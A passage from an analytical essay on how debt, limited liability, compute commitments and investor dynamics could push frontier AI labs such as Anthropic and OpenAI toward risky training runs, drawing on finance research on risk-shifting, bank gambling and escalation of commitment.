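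For example, a company that owes 40 could have three options that fit their assumptions. Selling up brings in 55 for certain. Continuing has a 40% chance of producing 100, a 40% chance of 50 and a 20% chance of nothing. Gambling has an equal chance of producing 100 or nothing.

| Choice | Expected total value | Lenders expect | Shareholders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell up | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| Continue | 60 | 32 | 28 |
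| Gamble | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Continuing is best overall, but neither the lenders nor the shareholders prefer it. Lenders would rather sell up, because they would get all their money back and have nothing to gain from the chance of 100. Shareholders would slightly prefer to gamble. If the company owed only 20, they would prefer to continue, because continuing would be worth 44 to them and gambling 40. They prefer to gamble once the debt exceeds about 33.

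Dewatripont and Tirole saw a use for lenders' excessive caution. In their model, managers want to keep the company going because they enjoy running it, so the threat of a takeover by cautious lenders gives them a reason to work hard and avoid bad results. The best arrangement leaves shareholders in control until results turn bad, then passes control to lenders. For a bank, breaching a minimum capital requirement can trigger this transfer. Shareholders who want to keep control after a loss have to put in new money, which they will do only if they think the prospects are good enough.

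The theory assumes that no contract can specify the right decision in advance. Vives (1996), reviewing the two economists' book on bank regulation, accepted that this assumption was common practice but pointed out that economists had no well-established explanation for why contracts are incomplete. The assumption looks reasonable for a training run, because much of the relevant evidence arrives only after investors commit their money.

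A lab's largest fixed obligations are to compute suppliers, and the published terms of their contracts don't let suppliers choose or veto the lab's next training run after a bad one. Suppliers can insist on payment, and could presumably cut off the chips if the lab defaulted. Until then, the same people stay in charge of the lab despite the setback.

### Gambling without any debt

Paying off the lenders removes the incentive to gamble in the first example, but it would not help if the losses fell on people who had never lent the lab anything.

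Suppose a lab has no debt and its cautious plan is worth 90. A riskier run has a 45% chance of making the lab worth 250 and a 55% chance of making it worth nothing. That 55% includes a 1% chance that the run does 10,000 of damage to outsiders.

Shareholders expect 112.5 from the run, which is 45% of 250, so they prefer it to caution. The expected damage is 1% of 10,000, or 100. The run is therefore worth 12.5 to everyone combined, far below the 90 from caution. A court order for full compensation would not change the shareholders' expected return, because their shares are already worthless whenever the damage occurs.

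A safety setback makes no difference to the shareholders either. Suppose the lab first put the chance of disaster at 0.1%. The expected damage would be 10, leaving a total of 102.5 for everyone combined, which is better than the total from caution. Then a safety test raises the estimate to 1%, and the expected damage rises to 100. The total drops to 12.5 and the lab should stop, but the shareholders' figure stays at 112.5.

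Debt and limited liability are separate causes of excessive risk, since the shareholders in the first example gamble only because the lab has borrowed, while those in the second gamble even though it has no debt. Jensen and Meckling remarked that limited liability shifts the basic risk of a business to someone else rather than removing it. Lenders accept that risk in return for higher interest, and can refuse to lend. The potential victims of an AI disaster have signed no contract and receive no interest, so nothing makes the lab's owners pay for the risk in advance.

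Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of immense liabilities for damage its models cause, from data breaches to catastrophic disruption, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Shareholders would care about the smaller claims, which the company could pay, but their concern stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

### What holds gambling back

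Many troubled companies avoid gambling, so these incentives don't fully explain how such companies behave. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* documents troubled American banks reducing their risk.

A company that survives can go on making money, which is one reason to avoid risks that could destroy it. Hellmann and his co-authors call the present value of a bank's future profits its franchise value. In their model, a bank that gambles and fails loses its licence and all those profits, so a bank with a high franchise value has a reason to be prudent even when a gamble would earn more this year.

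Suppose the indebted lab's future business is worth F to shareholders if the lab survives its setback, and nothing if it goes bankrupt, because customers and staff would leave. Under the cautious plan, the lab is 10 short of its debt, but shareholders could put in 10 and keep F. Under the risky run, they expect 30 plus a 20% chance of keeping F. Caution is better for them if F − 10 is greater than 30 + 0.2F, which is true when F is more than 50.

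Having future business to lose protects outsiders too. In the debt-free example, shareholders would do better with caution than with the dangerous run if the business they would lose in a failure was worth more than about 41. This may be the strongest reason for a successful lab to be careful. But it depends on failure destroying the business, and the protection does not increase with the number of people who could be hurt.

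Competition weakens this restraint because it lowers the profits a survivor can expect. Hellmann and colleagues argued that financial liberalisation had made banks more fragile in this way. A performance setback also weakens it. When customers leave for a better model, the lab loses both future business and the value that covered its debts.

The shift towards risk may be abrupt. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Suarez, 1994) models a bank that switches suddenly from safe to risky behaviour, which might explain why solvency problems appear with little warning. *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, a Bank of England study, also finds that risk-taking jumps at a particular level of capital. It finds that frequent audits restrain risk-taking better in the long run than minimum capital standards do. If labs behave similarly, years of prudent decisions would be weak evidence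 of what a lab would do after a large enough loss.

Companies that need to borrow again have another reason for restraint. *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Berg and Heider, 2024) gives an example in which an owner has assets of 100, 70 of it borrowed, and must refinance the debt halfway through. She can play safe or take a bet with equal chances of adding or subtracting 20. If she wins, her stake rises from 30 to 50. If she loses, she still has assets of 80 against a debt of 70, but lenders now expect her to gamble again. They charge enough to cover the cost of a possible bankruptcy, which cuts her stake from 10 to 5. The bet therefore leaves her with 27.5 on average, less than the 30 she keeps by playing safe.

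The fear of losing access to cheap borrowing discourages a company from gambling only when it has a moderate amount of debt. A company with very little debt can lose the bet and still borrow cheaply. One with a great deal of debt has already lost that access, so the usual incentive to gamble returns. The debt must also be short-term, because a long-term lender sets its interest rate once and cannot raise it later.

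That qualification is important for a lab because ordinary lenders and new shareholders can ask for better terms each time it raises money, but a supplier with a ten-year compute contract has already agreed its price. Some of Anthropic's financing does reprice, but unhelpfully. Missed revenue conditions trigger the higher interest that UA.News reported on its Broadcom notes, regardless of the risks the lab has taken, and this interest adds to what the lab owes just when its value has fallen.

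Customers can also impose discipline. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of the 1970s computer industry. A business that bought a large computer depended on its maker for years of maintenance and software, so it would avoid a maker that seemed likely to fail. A company that builds its products on one lab's models has a similar worry, although it can usually switch labs more easily than a business could replace a mainframe. A lab that wants long contracts with such customers therefore has a reason to stay well away from bankruptcy. Once a lab is close to bankruptcy, though, losing those customers would make its finances worse.

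Finally, lenders and shareholders can renegotiate. In the first example, the lenders expect only 36 if the lab goes ahead with the risky run. They could offer to reduce the debt from 100 to just under 50 before the lab decides. The shareholders would then expect slightly more than 40 from caution and about 40 from the risky run, so they would choose caution. The lenders would collect nearly 50, and both groups would be better off than under the risky run.

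One bank can easily make that bargain, but a dozen suppliers with loans of their own would find it much harder. OpenAI already faces a version of this problem. IFR, a financial news service, reported bank projections that more than $80 billion of the company's deferred commitments would fall due in 2026, and that suppliers might struggle to accept smaller or later payments because their own investors were criticising them for relying so heavily on one customer. Outsiders who might be harmed take no part in such negotiations.

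### When would a cash-rich lab reach the danger zone?

A lab as rich as Anthropic, whose stock market value is above $1 trillion, is in a very different position from the lab in the first example. Cash raises the value of every plan by the same amount. In that example, an extra 60 in cash would have offset the setback and made caution attractive again. But a lab with plenty of cash can also start a risky run without persuading anyone to fund it.

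Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments is large relative to its cash, but the whole sum should not count as D, because the lab gets computing power in return. The burden is the gap between what the lab must pay and what the chips can earn. If the lab has promised to pay 100 for computing power worth 100, the contract is no burden. If the market value of that computing power falls to 60, the contract is equivalent to a debt of 40.

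This means a lab's own setback is less dangerous to it than a slump in the whole industry. If Anthropic fell behind a rival, it could probably pass its computing power on to someone else, if its contracts allowed that. In a slump, the lab's value would fall while the burden of its contracts grew. Using less computing power would not remove that burden, because Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments, as CNA reported. The SpaceX contract is an exception because Anthropic will be able to leave it at short notice.

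Growth matters too, because Anthropic signed these contracts for a much larger business than it has today. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered all the capacity. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's rate of $81 billion a year, those five contracts would cost about $22 billion a year more than the company took in, before it paid its staff or sales partners. Anthropic could cover a gap of that size with cash for several years, and investors might cover it for longer.

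Anthropic's debts would give its shareholders a strong reason to gamble only if several things happened together. The company would have to spend most of its cash, and its revenue would have to stall or fall while the price of computing power dropped. Its remaining business would have to be worth too little for investors to rescue it. It would also need a risky project with a large enough possible payoff. That last condition is probably the easiest for a frontier lab to meet, since someone there will nearly always believe that the next model could transform the company's fortunes.

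OpenAI's incentive to gamble is harder to judge. At the end of March 2026 it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, but it had about $665 billion of purchase commitments that did not appear on its balance sheet, according to figures from The Information in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Its borrowing alone could therefore understate its reason to gamble. Investors still valued the company at $1.25 trillion in the autumn, so its shareholders had plenty to lose. But that valuation depends on a great deal of growth, and a serious setback could reduce it quickly while the commitments stayed the same.

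The incentive to take risks because outsiders would bear some of the harm doesn't depend on any of these conditions. A very valuable lab has more to lose from a disaster than a struggling one, so its shareholders should be more careful. But $10 trillion in damage would be several times what either company is worth, and shareholders would have no financial reason to care about the damage beyond their company's value.

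## Do companies in trouble take bigger risks in practice?

Some companies in trouble take bigger risks, but many become more cautious. The best-known cases of risk-shifting come from finance, where government insurance or rising house prices gave lenders little reason to watch borrowers closely. Oil companies whose banks watched them closely cut their riskiest projects as bankruptcy approached. AI labs owe most of their money to suppliers, not banks, so the reason for this difference matters for predicting how they would behave.

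### Savings institutions and a mortgage lender

A thrift is an American savings institution that lends mainly to home buyers. In a mutual thrift, the depositors are also the owners, so they gain nothing by shifting risk from owners to depositors. A stock thrift has separate shareholders, who can gain from taking risks at the expense of depositors or, in practice, of the government fund that insures the deposits. That insurance also gives depositors little reason to withdraw their money from a reckless thrift.

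*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) compared stock and mutual thrifts between 1982 and 1988, when much of the industry was in crisis. Profits varied more at stock thrifts, and thrifts that switched from mutual to stock ownership then invested more in risky assets. Esty's companion case study followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One converted to stock ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It eventually failed, but still paid its controlling shareholders significant sums.

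Comparing the same thrift before and after a conversion is more convincing than comparing two different thrifts. But a thrift might convert to raise money for risks it already planned to take, so the change of ownership may not have caused all of the extra risk.

The pattern reappeared two decades later. In *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025) found that small mutual thrifts failed at a much lower rate than small stock thrifts in the housing bust of 2007–13. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for local economic shocks and other differences between the thrifts. Both comparisons link shareholder ownership to risk, but they are weaker evidence that setbacks increase risk-taking, because stock thrifts may have taken more risk in good times too.

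New Century, once the second-largest subprime mortgage lender in the United States, is an example of a company reacting to bad news. Subprime loans go to borrowers who don't meet conventional lending standards. At the end of 2003, New Century held $5.4 billion of its own loans as long-term investments. Many paid fixed interest, while the cost of the company's own borrowing moved with the market. In 2004, the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. *Going for broke* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2010) roughly estimates that the rise would reduce the company's equity from $1.3 billion to about $1 billion.

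New Century responded by shifting toward interest-only loans, which grew from 2% to 20% of its new lending in 2004, according to *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis* (2012), a later account by the same economists. Borrowers repay no principal on these loans for the first two years or more, and then their monthly payments jump. Many would have to refinance at that point, which they could do only if their homes had gained value.

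Although the new borrowers had higher incomes and better credit scores, interest-only loans were 8.5 percentage points more likely to default where house prices grew slowly, a large difference given their average default rate of 12.8%. New Century, which went bankrupt in 2007, already depended on house prices through the loans it had kept, and the new loans increased that dependence.

Shareholders might want both bets to depend on the same thing. Suppose a lender will survive only if house prices rise, which has a 50% chance of happening. It can make a safe loan that returns 6 whatever happens, or an interest-only loan that returns 10 if prices rise and nothing if they fall. The safe loan returns more on average, 6 rather than 5. But if prices fall, the lender's creditors take everything it has, so shareholders get nothing from either loan. They therefore prefer the interest-only loan, which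 returns more if prices rise.

A company can have reason to take bigger risks even when it is unlikely to fail. Landier and colleagues calculated that, assuming a 3% probability of default, New Century's shareholders could prefer some investments that were worse on average than holding cash. A lab with very large compute commitments is in a similar position, because it can meet them only if demand for AI keeps growing. Its shareholders have some reason to favour projects that pay off if demand grows, such as an even larger model, over projects that would help the lab survive a slump.

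A serious objection to this reading of New Century is that the rest of the industry moved towards the same kinds of loan. Homes had become expensive and interest rates were rising, so any lender that wanted to keep growing had a reason to offer low initial payments. Landier and colleagues answer that lenders which had kept more of their own loans in 2003 made more of these loans in 2005, though they could compare only a few lenders. They also found that New Century made more interest-only loans in regions where house prices moved with the value of its existing portfolio. That fits risk-shifting, but those were probably often the expensive regions where borrowers most needed low payments.

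### Industrial companies

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, looked for risk-shifting in the timing of investment. When the future is unusually uncertain, a healthy company is often better off delaying a project until it knows more. Shareholders in a distressed company may prefer to invest at once, because they need a wide spread of outcomes to have any chance of a gain. In 40 years of data, higher volatility led distressed companies to invest more, and their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. This evidence is indirect because the study measured how much companies invested and when, not how risky their projects were.

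Researchers can see which projects oil and gas companies choose, because the companies report spending on exploratory wells, which search for new deposits, separately from spending on development wells, which tap known ones. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that 26.4% of exploratory wells were unsuccessful, compared with 4.3% of development wells. A well takes between one month and a few months to drill, and a major discovery can transform a company's finances, so if distressed companies take bigger risks in any industry, they should do so in this one.

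Companies in trouble did not take bigger risks, on average, in a sample of 184 listed American companies from 1997 to 2010. These companies put an average of 32% of their capital spending into exploration. A one-standard-deviation rise in leverage, meaning debt relative to the company's value, reduced that share by 8.5%, to about 29%. For companies in the most indebted quarter of the sample, the reduction was 21.6%, to about 25%. Companies also explored less in the year before they went bankrupt, although only 16 in the sample went bankrupt.

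A company that plans to take fewer risks may feel able to borrow more, so its caution could explain its debt and not the other way round. Gilje therefore also studied the oil and gas price collapses of 1998 and 2008, which no company could control. They hurt some companies more than others because each owned a different mix of oil and gas. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% among the companies whose leverage rose most, and from 4% to 18% among other companies that had started with similar debts.

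In a 2015 draft of the paper, the harder-hit companies cut exploration's share of spending by about 24 percentage points relative to the comparison group, although total investment ended up similar in both groups. This estimate is much larger than the others, so its exact size deserves some scepticism, but all the estimates are in the same direction.

The caution was most common among companies with more bank debt, shorter loans and stricter financial covenants. The covenants required companies to meet financial tests, and none of them limited exploration. They probably still gave banks an indirect influence over drilling, because a company close to failing a test would want to keep its bank happy. Gilje acknowledges that companies do not end up with these kinds of debt at random. Banks may have lent more to companies whose managers were already careful.

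Hurricanes are another kind of setback that managers do not cause. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019), in *In the Path of the Storm*, found that moderately distressed industrial companies invested in riskier and less valuable lines of business after a hurricane struck them. Highly distressed companies did not, because they had broken covenants and creditors had gained control. This partly reconciles the oil companies' caution with Eisdorfer's results. It also suggests that the most dangerous time may come before the worst of the crisis, when shareholders have lost enough to want a gamble but lenders cannot yet stop them.

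### Company pension funds

Many American companies promise their workers a fixed pension and invest in a fund to pay for it. If a company fails and its fund is short, a government insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, pays the pensions up to a legal limit. A struggling company could therefore put the fund into shares, benefit if they rose, and leave much of the loss to the insurer if they fell.

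Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that companies in trouble took less risk with their pension investments. Companies with poorly funded pensions and weak credit ratings put more of their pension money into government debt and cash, while those with well-funded pensions and strong ratings put more into shares. Individual companies followed the same pattern as their condition changed. Rauh attributes this largely to companies' wish to avoid costly financial distress. If pension investments lose money, a company that stays in business has to make up the loss, possibly when it can least afford to.

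*Risk shifting in pension investment* argues that this test was too broad, because a company gains from gambling only if it is in financial distress and its pension fund is also severely short of money. Among companies that met both conditions, it found behaviour consistent with risk-shifting. The effect was weaker in the United Kingdom, where riskier pension schemes pay higher insurance premiums. The two pension studies are compatible because most weak companies expect to survive and bear their own losses, while a few are in bad enough shape to leave those losses to someone else.

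### Why the results differ

An experiment can change one condition at a time, which is nearly impossible with real companies. In *An Experimental Analysis of Risk-Shifting Behavior*, Hernandez-Lagos, Povel and Sertsios (2017) gave high-level managers a series of investment decisions. The managers shifted risk when the setup was simple. They did so less when the company had future business to lose by failing (a continuation value) or when their own reputation was at stake, and not at all when both applied.

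Oil companies usually have both, since they expect to drill again next year and to need the same banks. The owners of a deeply insolvent thrift had much less future business to protect, and its depositors did not care about its reputation as long as the government insured them. But government insurance does not always lead to gambling. The evidence mentioned earlier shows that troubled American banks reduced risk.

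Managers can be more cautious than their shareholders would like, because a shareholder can own stock in fifty companies, while a manager has one job and may struggle to find another after a bankruptcy. Owning a lot of the company's stock brings a manager's interests closer to those of other shareholders. In 2005 New Century's three founders still held shares worth $147 million, which Landier and colleagues take as evidence that the company's strategy was meant to benefit shareholders.

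New Century's case, however, suggests that short-term lenders restrain a company only if they recognise the danger in time. Much like the oil companies that became more careful, New Century had no insured deposits and relied partly on short-term credit. But its lenders held mortgages as security and may have seen no reason to intervene while house prices were rising.

### Which of these conditions do AI labs share?

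Gilje avoided using research spending to measure risk because research projects usually take years, too long to rescue a company that might go bankrupt next year. A training run is far quicker, and a much better model can bring in customers soon after its release. In speed, a lab's next run is more like an exploratory well than ordinary corporate research, and a lab in trouble could reasonably hope that the run would bring in money soon enough to save it.

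The table ranks the conditions from the one that labs share most to the one they share least.

| Condition | Usual effect on risk | How far AI labs share it |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable future business | Lowers it | Strongly, with Anthropic and OpenAI each worth over $1 trillion |
| Need to raise money again | Lowers it | OpenAI probably more than Anthropic, which has plenty of cash |
| Managers who fear for their jobs | Lowers it | Partly, since founders and senior staff also own valuable shares |
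| Bank loans with covenants | Lowers it | Weakly; Anthropic's bank credit line is tiny beside its compute commitments |
| Short-term debt | Lowers it, if lenders are alert | Weakly, because the large compute contracts mostly run for years |
| Government guarantees | Raises it | No known equivalent of deposit insurance |

For now, this list is fairly reassuring, but a severe setback would leave a lab with less future business to protect and fewer willing investors. In the oil industry, banks and debt covenants seem to have provided much of the restraint at that stage, and labs have few bank lenders or covenants. Gilje's results are therefore a poor guide to what a distressed lab would do.

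An AI lab in trouble may be more like the moderately distressed companies in the hurricane study. It might stay in that dangerous state longer than they did, because its suppliers seem to have no comparable way to take control.

Private guarantees could also have some of the effect that deposit insurance had on thrifts, by giving lenders less reason to monitor the borrower. Broadcom's guarantee, for example, gives the senior lenders behind Anthropic's chip leases less reason to monitor Anthropic. Broadcom itself has more reason to do so, but it also sells chips and might be reluctant to ask a large customer to slow down.

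### Harm to people outside the company

In all the company studies, the people who stood to lose from a gamble had a financial claim, as lenders, depositors, pensioners or the insurers behind them. Oil drilling can also injure workers and pollute the sea, but Gilje's measure of risk covers only how much a company spends looking for new deposits. An oil company short of cash could drill fewer exploratory wells and skimp on maintenance, and it would look more cautious by this measure. Similarly, a struggling lab might choose a smaller, more predictable training run while cutting the testing that would reveal whether the model was dangerous.

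Lenders are unlikely to fill this gap, because they enforce covenants to get their money back. They might even object if a lab withheld a dangerous model that would have sold well.

Some laboratory experiments come closer to the problem because they let one participant's losses fall on others. *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, by Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, reports an experiment in which people took more risk when the group would absorb some of their losses, but far less than theory predicted. They behaved as though they felt responsible for the others. This restraint weakened as they repeated the game, which is discouraging because AI companies make the same kind of decision with every new model.

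People may also persuade themselves that a risky choice is safe. In *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023) gave participants an unclear signal about a risky investment's chances, then asked how much to put into it. According to the Berlin School of Economics, some participants bore all of their own losses, some shared them with a passive third party, and some had limited liability without hurting anyone else.

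Limited liability made people invest more, as expected, but it also made them more optimistic about the investment. The published version, *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, attributes more than a third of the extra investment to this convenient optimism. Participants could even take larger risks when failure would hurt someone else, apparently because they needed a better justification for the gamble and so convinced themselves that success was more likely.

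Such experiments involve small sums and only financial harm, so they don't justify applying the one-third figure to a frontier lab. But the mechanism seems quite plausible there, because safety tests also give unclear signals, and an executive with a large shareholding could look at a worrying result and sincerely conclude that the danger was small.

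## Why do existing backers keep paying when outsiders would not?

A lab's backers can keep funding a bad plan even when the lab has no debt and plenty of money. If they have already paid for half of a project, they may do better to finish it than to abandon it. Stopping could also frighten other investors, embarrass whoever approved the original investment, or deprive a supplier of one of its largest customers. Someone who hasn't yet invested in the lab has few of these reasons to fund it.

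### Why finishing can pay when starting did not

A company has what economists call a soft budget constraint when its funder cannot hold it to the budget they first agreed. Around 1980, János Kornai described this problem in socialist countries, where factory managers could ignore losses because they knew the state would cover them. Political motives, such as avoiding unemployment, partly explain these bailouts. But *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a bank interested only in profit can also end up rescuing bad projects.

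In their model, a good project pays off after one stage, while a poor one returns nothing until someone has paid for a second stage. The entrepreneur knows from the start which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after paying for the first stage.

Suppose a bank funds projects in stages that cost $100 million each. A good project needs only one stage and returns $150 million. A poor one needs two stages, plus $35 million of close supervision by the bank, and returns $160 million on average. That is $235 million in all, so nobody would knowingly start a poor project. But once the bank has spent the first $100 million, it does better to continue than to stop and lose all of it, because spending another $135 million returns $160 million on average and reduces its loss to $75 million.

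The bank compares only future costs with future returns, so it is not committing the sunk cost fallacy. But entrepreneurs can predict what it will do. In the model, an entrepreneur with a poor project gains if she completes it and loses if the bank cuts her off early, so a believable threat to stop funding would keep her from applying. The bank cannot make that threat believable. If 70% of applicants have good projects, it earns an average of $12.5 million per loan, compared with $50 million if only those with good projects applied.

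Splitting the money between two banks can solve this. Suppose the first bank can afford only one stage, so a second bank has to pay for the other. The finished project will be worth $200 million or nothing, and supervision by the first bank raises the chance of $200 million from 40% to 80%. The second bank cannot see how closely the first one supervises. Even if it expects the first bank to supervise well, it will want $125 million of the $200 million, because an 80% chance of $125 million is worth the $100 million it lends. That leaves the first bank $75 million after a success. Supervision would then be worth $30 million to the first bank but cost it $35 million, so it wouldn't supervise. Without supervision the project is worth only $80 million on average, so the second bank refuses to lend. Promoters of poor projects can foresee this and stay away.

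So outsiders may refuse to pay partly because they cannot check the work that would make finishing worthwhile. The model also suggests that a lab with one or two very rich backers will be harder to discipline than a start-up whose investors soon run out of money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each fund many more training runs alone. But Dewatripont and Maskin found that dispersed funding also discourages projects that are slow but very profitable. The founders of a lab that has lost money on several models in a row will presumably say it is this kind of project, but it could simply be a bad one.

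People who expect a rescue also have a reason to understate costs at the start. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, describes a consultant asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought planners take comfort in knowing that sponsors rarely abandon a project merely because it is late or over budget. A lab could similarly present its next training run as the last expensive one before profits begin.

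### Paying in instalments

Investors try to keep their freedom to stop by paying in instalments, a practice called staged financing. The economist Paul Gompers, who studied the practice in 1995, described it as a way for venture capitalists to gather information and keep the option of abandoning a company. It works only if the information is accurate, but founders have a reason to make their results look better than they are, because each instalment usually depends on those results.

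Suppose investors pay $50 million for the first stage of a plan and $100 million for the second. Half of all plans are sound and return $300 million, and the rest return nothing. If the first stage reveals which plans are sound, investors pay for the second stage only half the time. On average, they spend $100 million per plan and get back $150 million, for a profit of $50 million. If every founder can make the first-stage results look good enough to pass, investors always pay for both stages. They then spend $150 million per plan to get back an average of $150 million, so they gain nothing by paying in stages.

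Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha analysed this polishing of results in 2003 and argued that a convertible security can discourage it. Flattering results would encourage the investor to convert into shares, leaving the founder with less of the company. Better access to the company may help investors less than one would expect. Chicago Booth, a business school, described research on a start-up called Skycatch which suggests that managers make some decisions to persuade their investors to fund the next round. Some of what existing investors see could therefore be staged for them, though sophisticated investors are harder to fool.

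A lab can make its results look better by training a model to do well on published tests, without making it much more useful to customers. The known milestones in Anthropic's funding mostly concern revenue, computing capacity and equipment, which are harder to fake than test scores. But a lab could still bring revenue forward by offering discounts for early payment.

### What others infer from a refusal

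An existing backer has usually seen a company's accounts and unreleased work, so if it declines to invest again, outsiders will suspect that it knows something bad. *On Getting An Outside Lead*, a post on the venture investor's blog AVC, warns that when a firm known for readily leading funding rounds in companies it already backs makes no offer, the founder is in a "tricky spot".

An existing backer can rationally put money into a round that will probably lose money, because refusing could reduce the value of the shares it already owns. Suppose a backer owns $5 billion of a lab's shares and expects to lose half of any further $500 million it puts in. Investing would cost it $250 million on average. Refusing would cost it more than that if news of the refusal cut the value of its existing shares by over 5%.

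Leaving can also hurt a backer in its later deals. Venture capital firms usually invest in groups, called syndicates. Research described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) found that firms that had withdrawn from more syndicates were less likely to find partners for new ones. Firms that had worked with the abandoned co-investors were especially reluctant to partner with those that had withdrawn, probably because the co-investors had complained. A firm that withdraws faces this penalty whether or not its decision was wise.

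The pattern shows up in inside rounds, in which only existing investors take part. In *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?*, Broughman and Fried (2012) studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 or 2004. They found little sign of the common suspicion that venture capitalists use these rounds to buy shares in their own companies too cheaply. Almost every founder said that the investors had looked for outside money first and had funded the round themselves only when they couldn't get it. Valuations were also higher, relative to each company's later sale price, in inside rounds than in rounds with a new investor, which suggests that the existing investors paid too much.

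Broughman and Fried suggest that investors paid generously to avoid lawsuits from founders. Insiders may also be willing to overpay because part of the excess comes back to them. If an insider already owns 60% of a company and pays $10 million too much for new shares, $6 million of the excess goes into the value of the shares it already holds. An outsider would lose the full $10 million. Also, without an inside round, the company often has to close or be sold in a hurry. A venture firm would then have to write down its investment, which could make it harder to raise its next fund.

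*Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) found that rounds funded only by existing investors led to more failures, fewer stock market listings and lower returns than rounds with outside investors. This does not prove that the insiders were wrong to pay. Companies that outsiders reject are worse on average, and getting back half of the new money might still be better than losing everything already invested. When judging a lab after a setback, though, investment from a new investor at a real price is much better evidence than more money from an existing one.

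### Defending one's own decision

In the explanations so far, the backers have calculated correctly, at least from their own point of view. Escalation of commitment, by contrast, means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in or staked on it.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing a company's research money. Some chose which division to fund, while others took over after somebody else had chosen. All of them learned whether the choice had gone well or badly, then allocated more money. Students gave the most to the chosen division when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

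This result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to repeat it with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants instead put more into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks replications, lists a second attempt from 2022 with mixed results. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

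The evidence is better for a broader tendency to stick with things one has put money, time or work into. A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found that people escalated their commitment more when they had already spent more money or time. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Swapping had no downside, but 23% kept the ticket they had earned. About a third of this came from people's general attachment to things they own, so the work itself had a real but fairly modest effect.

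Students spending imaginary budgets in experiments are also in a very different position from an executive who has publicly said that the next model will work. Flyvbjerg argues that psychological biases dominate when the stakes are low, as they are in most experiments, and that deliberate distortion dominates in very large projects with a lot of internal politics. He may underrate honest error, and he and Kahneman argued about this for years before agreeing that both bias and distortion matter. But a lab's training budget clearly belongs with the large, political projects. An investment partner who championed a lab, or a research head who designed the disappointing run, has a career reason to recommend another attempt even if they feel no attachment to the money already spent.

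### When the shareholder is also the supplier

A strategic investor (a shareholder that also sells to the lab) gets some of its money back as profit on sales, like the chip company in the circular financing example. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends 80% of it on the company's services. At a 40% profit margin, the cloud company makes $3.2 billion on those $8 billion of sales, so it breaks even if its shares in the lab are worth $6.8 billion. A fund that invested the same amount at the same share price would need its shares to be worth the full $10 billion.

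More generally, a strategic investor that invests I in a lab breaks even when its shares are worth I × (1 − s × m × n), where s is the fraction of the investment that the lab spends with the investor, m is the investor's profit margin, and n is the fraction of those sales that the investor would not have made otherwise.

Critics of circular financing tend to assume that n is 1, as in the example. If the cloud company could have sold half of that capacity to other customers at the same margin, the investment brings it only $1.6 billion of extra profit, and the shares it bought must be worth $8.4 billion. If it could have sold all the capacity elsewhere, it has no advantage over the fund. Computing power was scarce enough in 2026 that Anthropic paid high prices for short-term capacity, so the advantage is probably small at the moment. It would grow in a slump, because a supplier with idle chips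 would gain a sale it could not otherwise make, at little extra cost, just when ordinary investors were leaving.

The sum also leaves out what the lab buys from a backer with other people's money. Suppose a lab will fail unless its computing supplier funds a $10 billion rescue. If the lab survives, it will spend $20 billion a year of its customers' payments on computing power that the supplier could not sell to anyone else. At a 40% margin, the supplier makes $8 billion a year and recovers the $10 billion in 15 months, even if its shares in the lab turn out to be worthless.

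A supplier with this much to gain wants the lab to survive and keep buying, so it doesn't necessarily want the lab to gamble. It may like a bigger training run because the run uses more chips, but if the run ruined the lab, the supplier would lose both its shares and its customer. How the supplier views a pause after a safety setback depends on the contract. If the lab has to pay for the chips regardless, the supplier loses little while they sit idle, but if it also earns fees from reselling the lab's models, it loses money when the lab withdraws one.

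### Do venture capitalists stop too late?

In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) studied American venture capital investments between 1989 and 2004 and interviewed people in the industry. Firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though the evidence suggested expected returns were falling. This result is more troubling than one from a classroom experiment because these are professional investors with money at stake and a lot of experience of failure.

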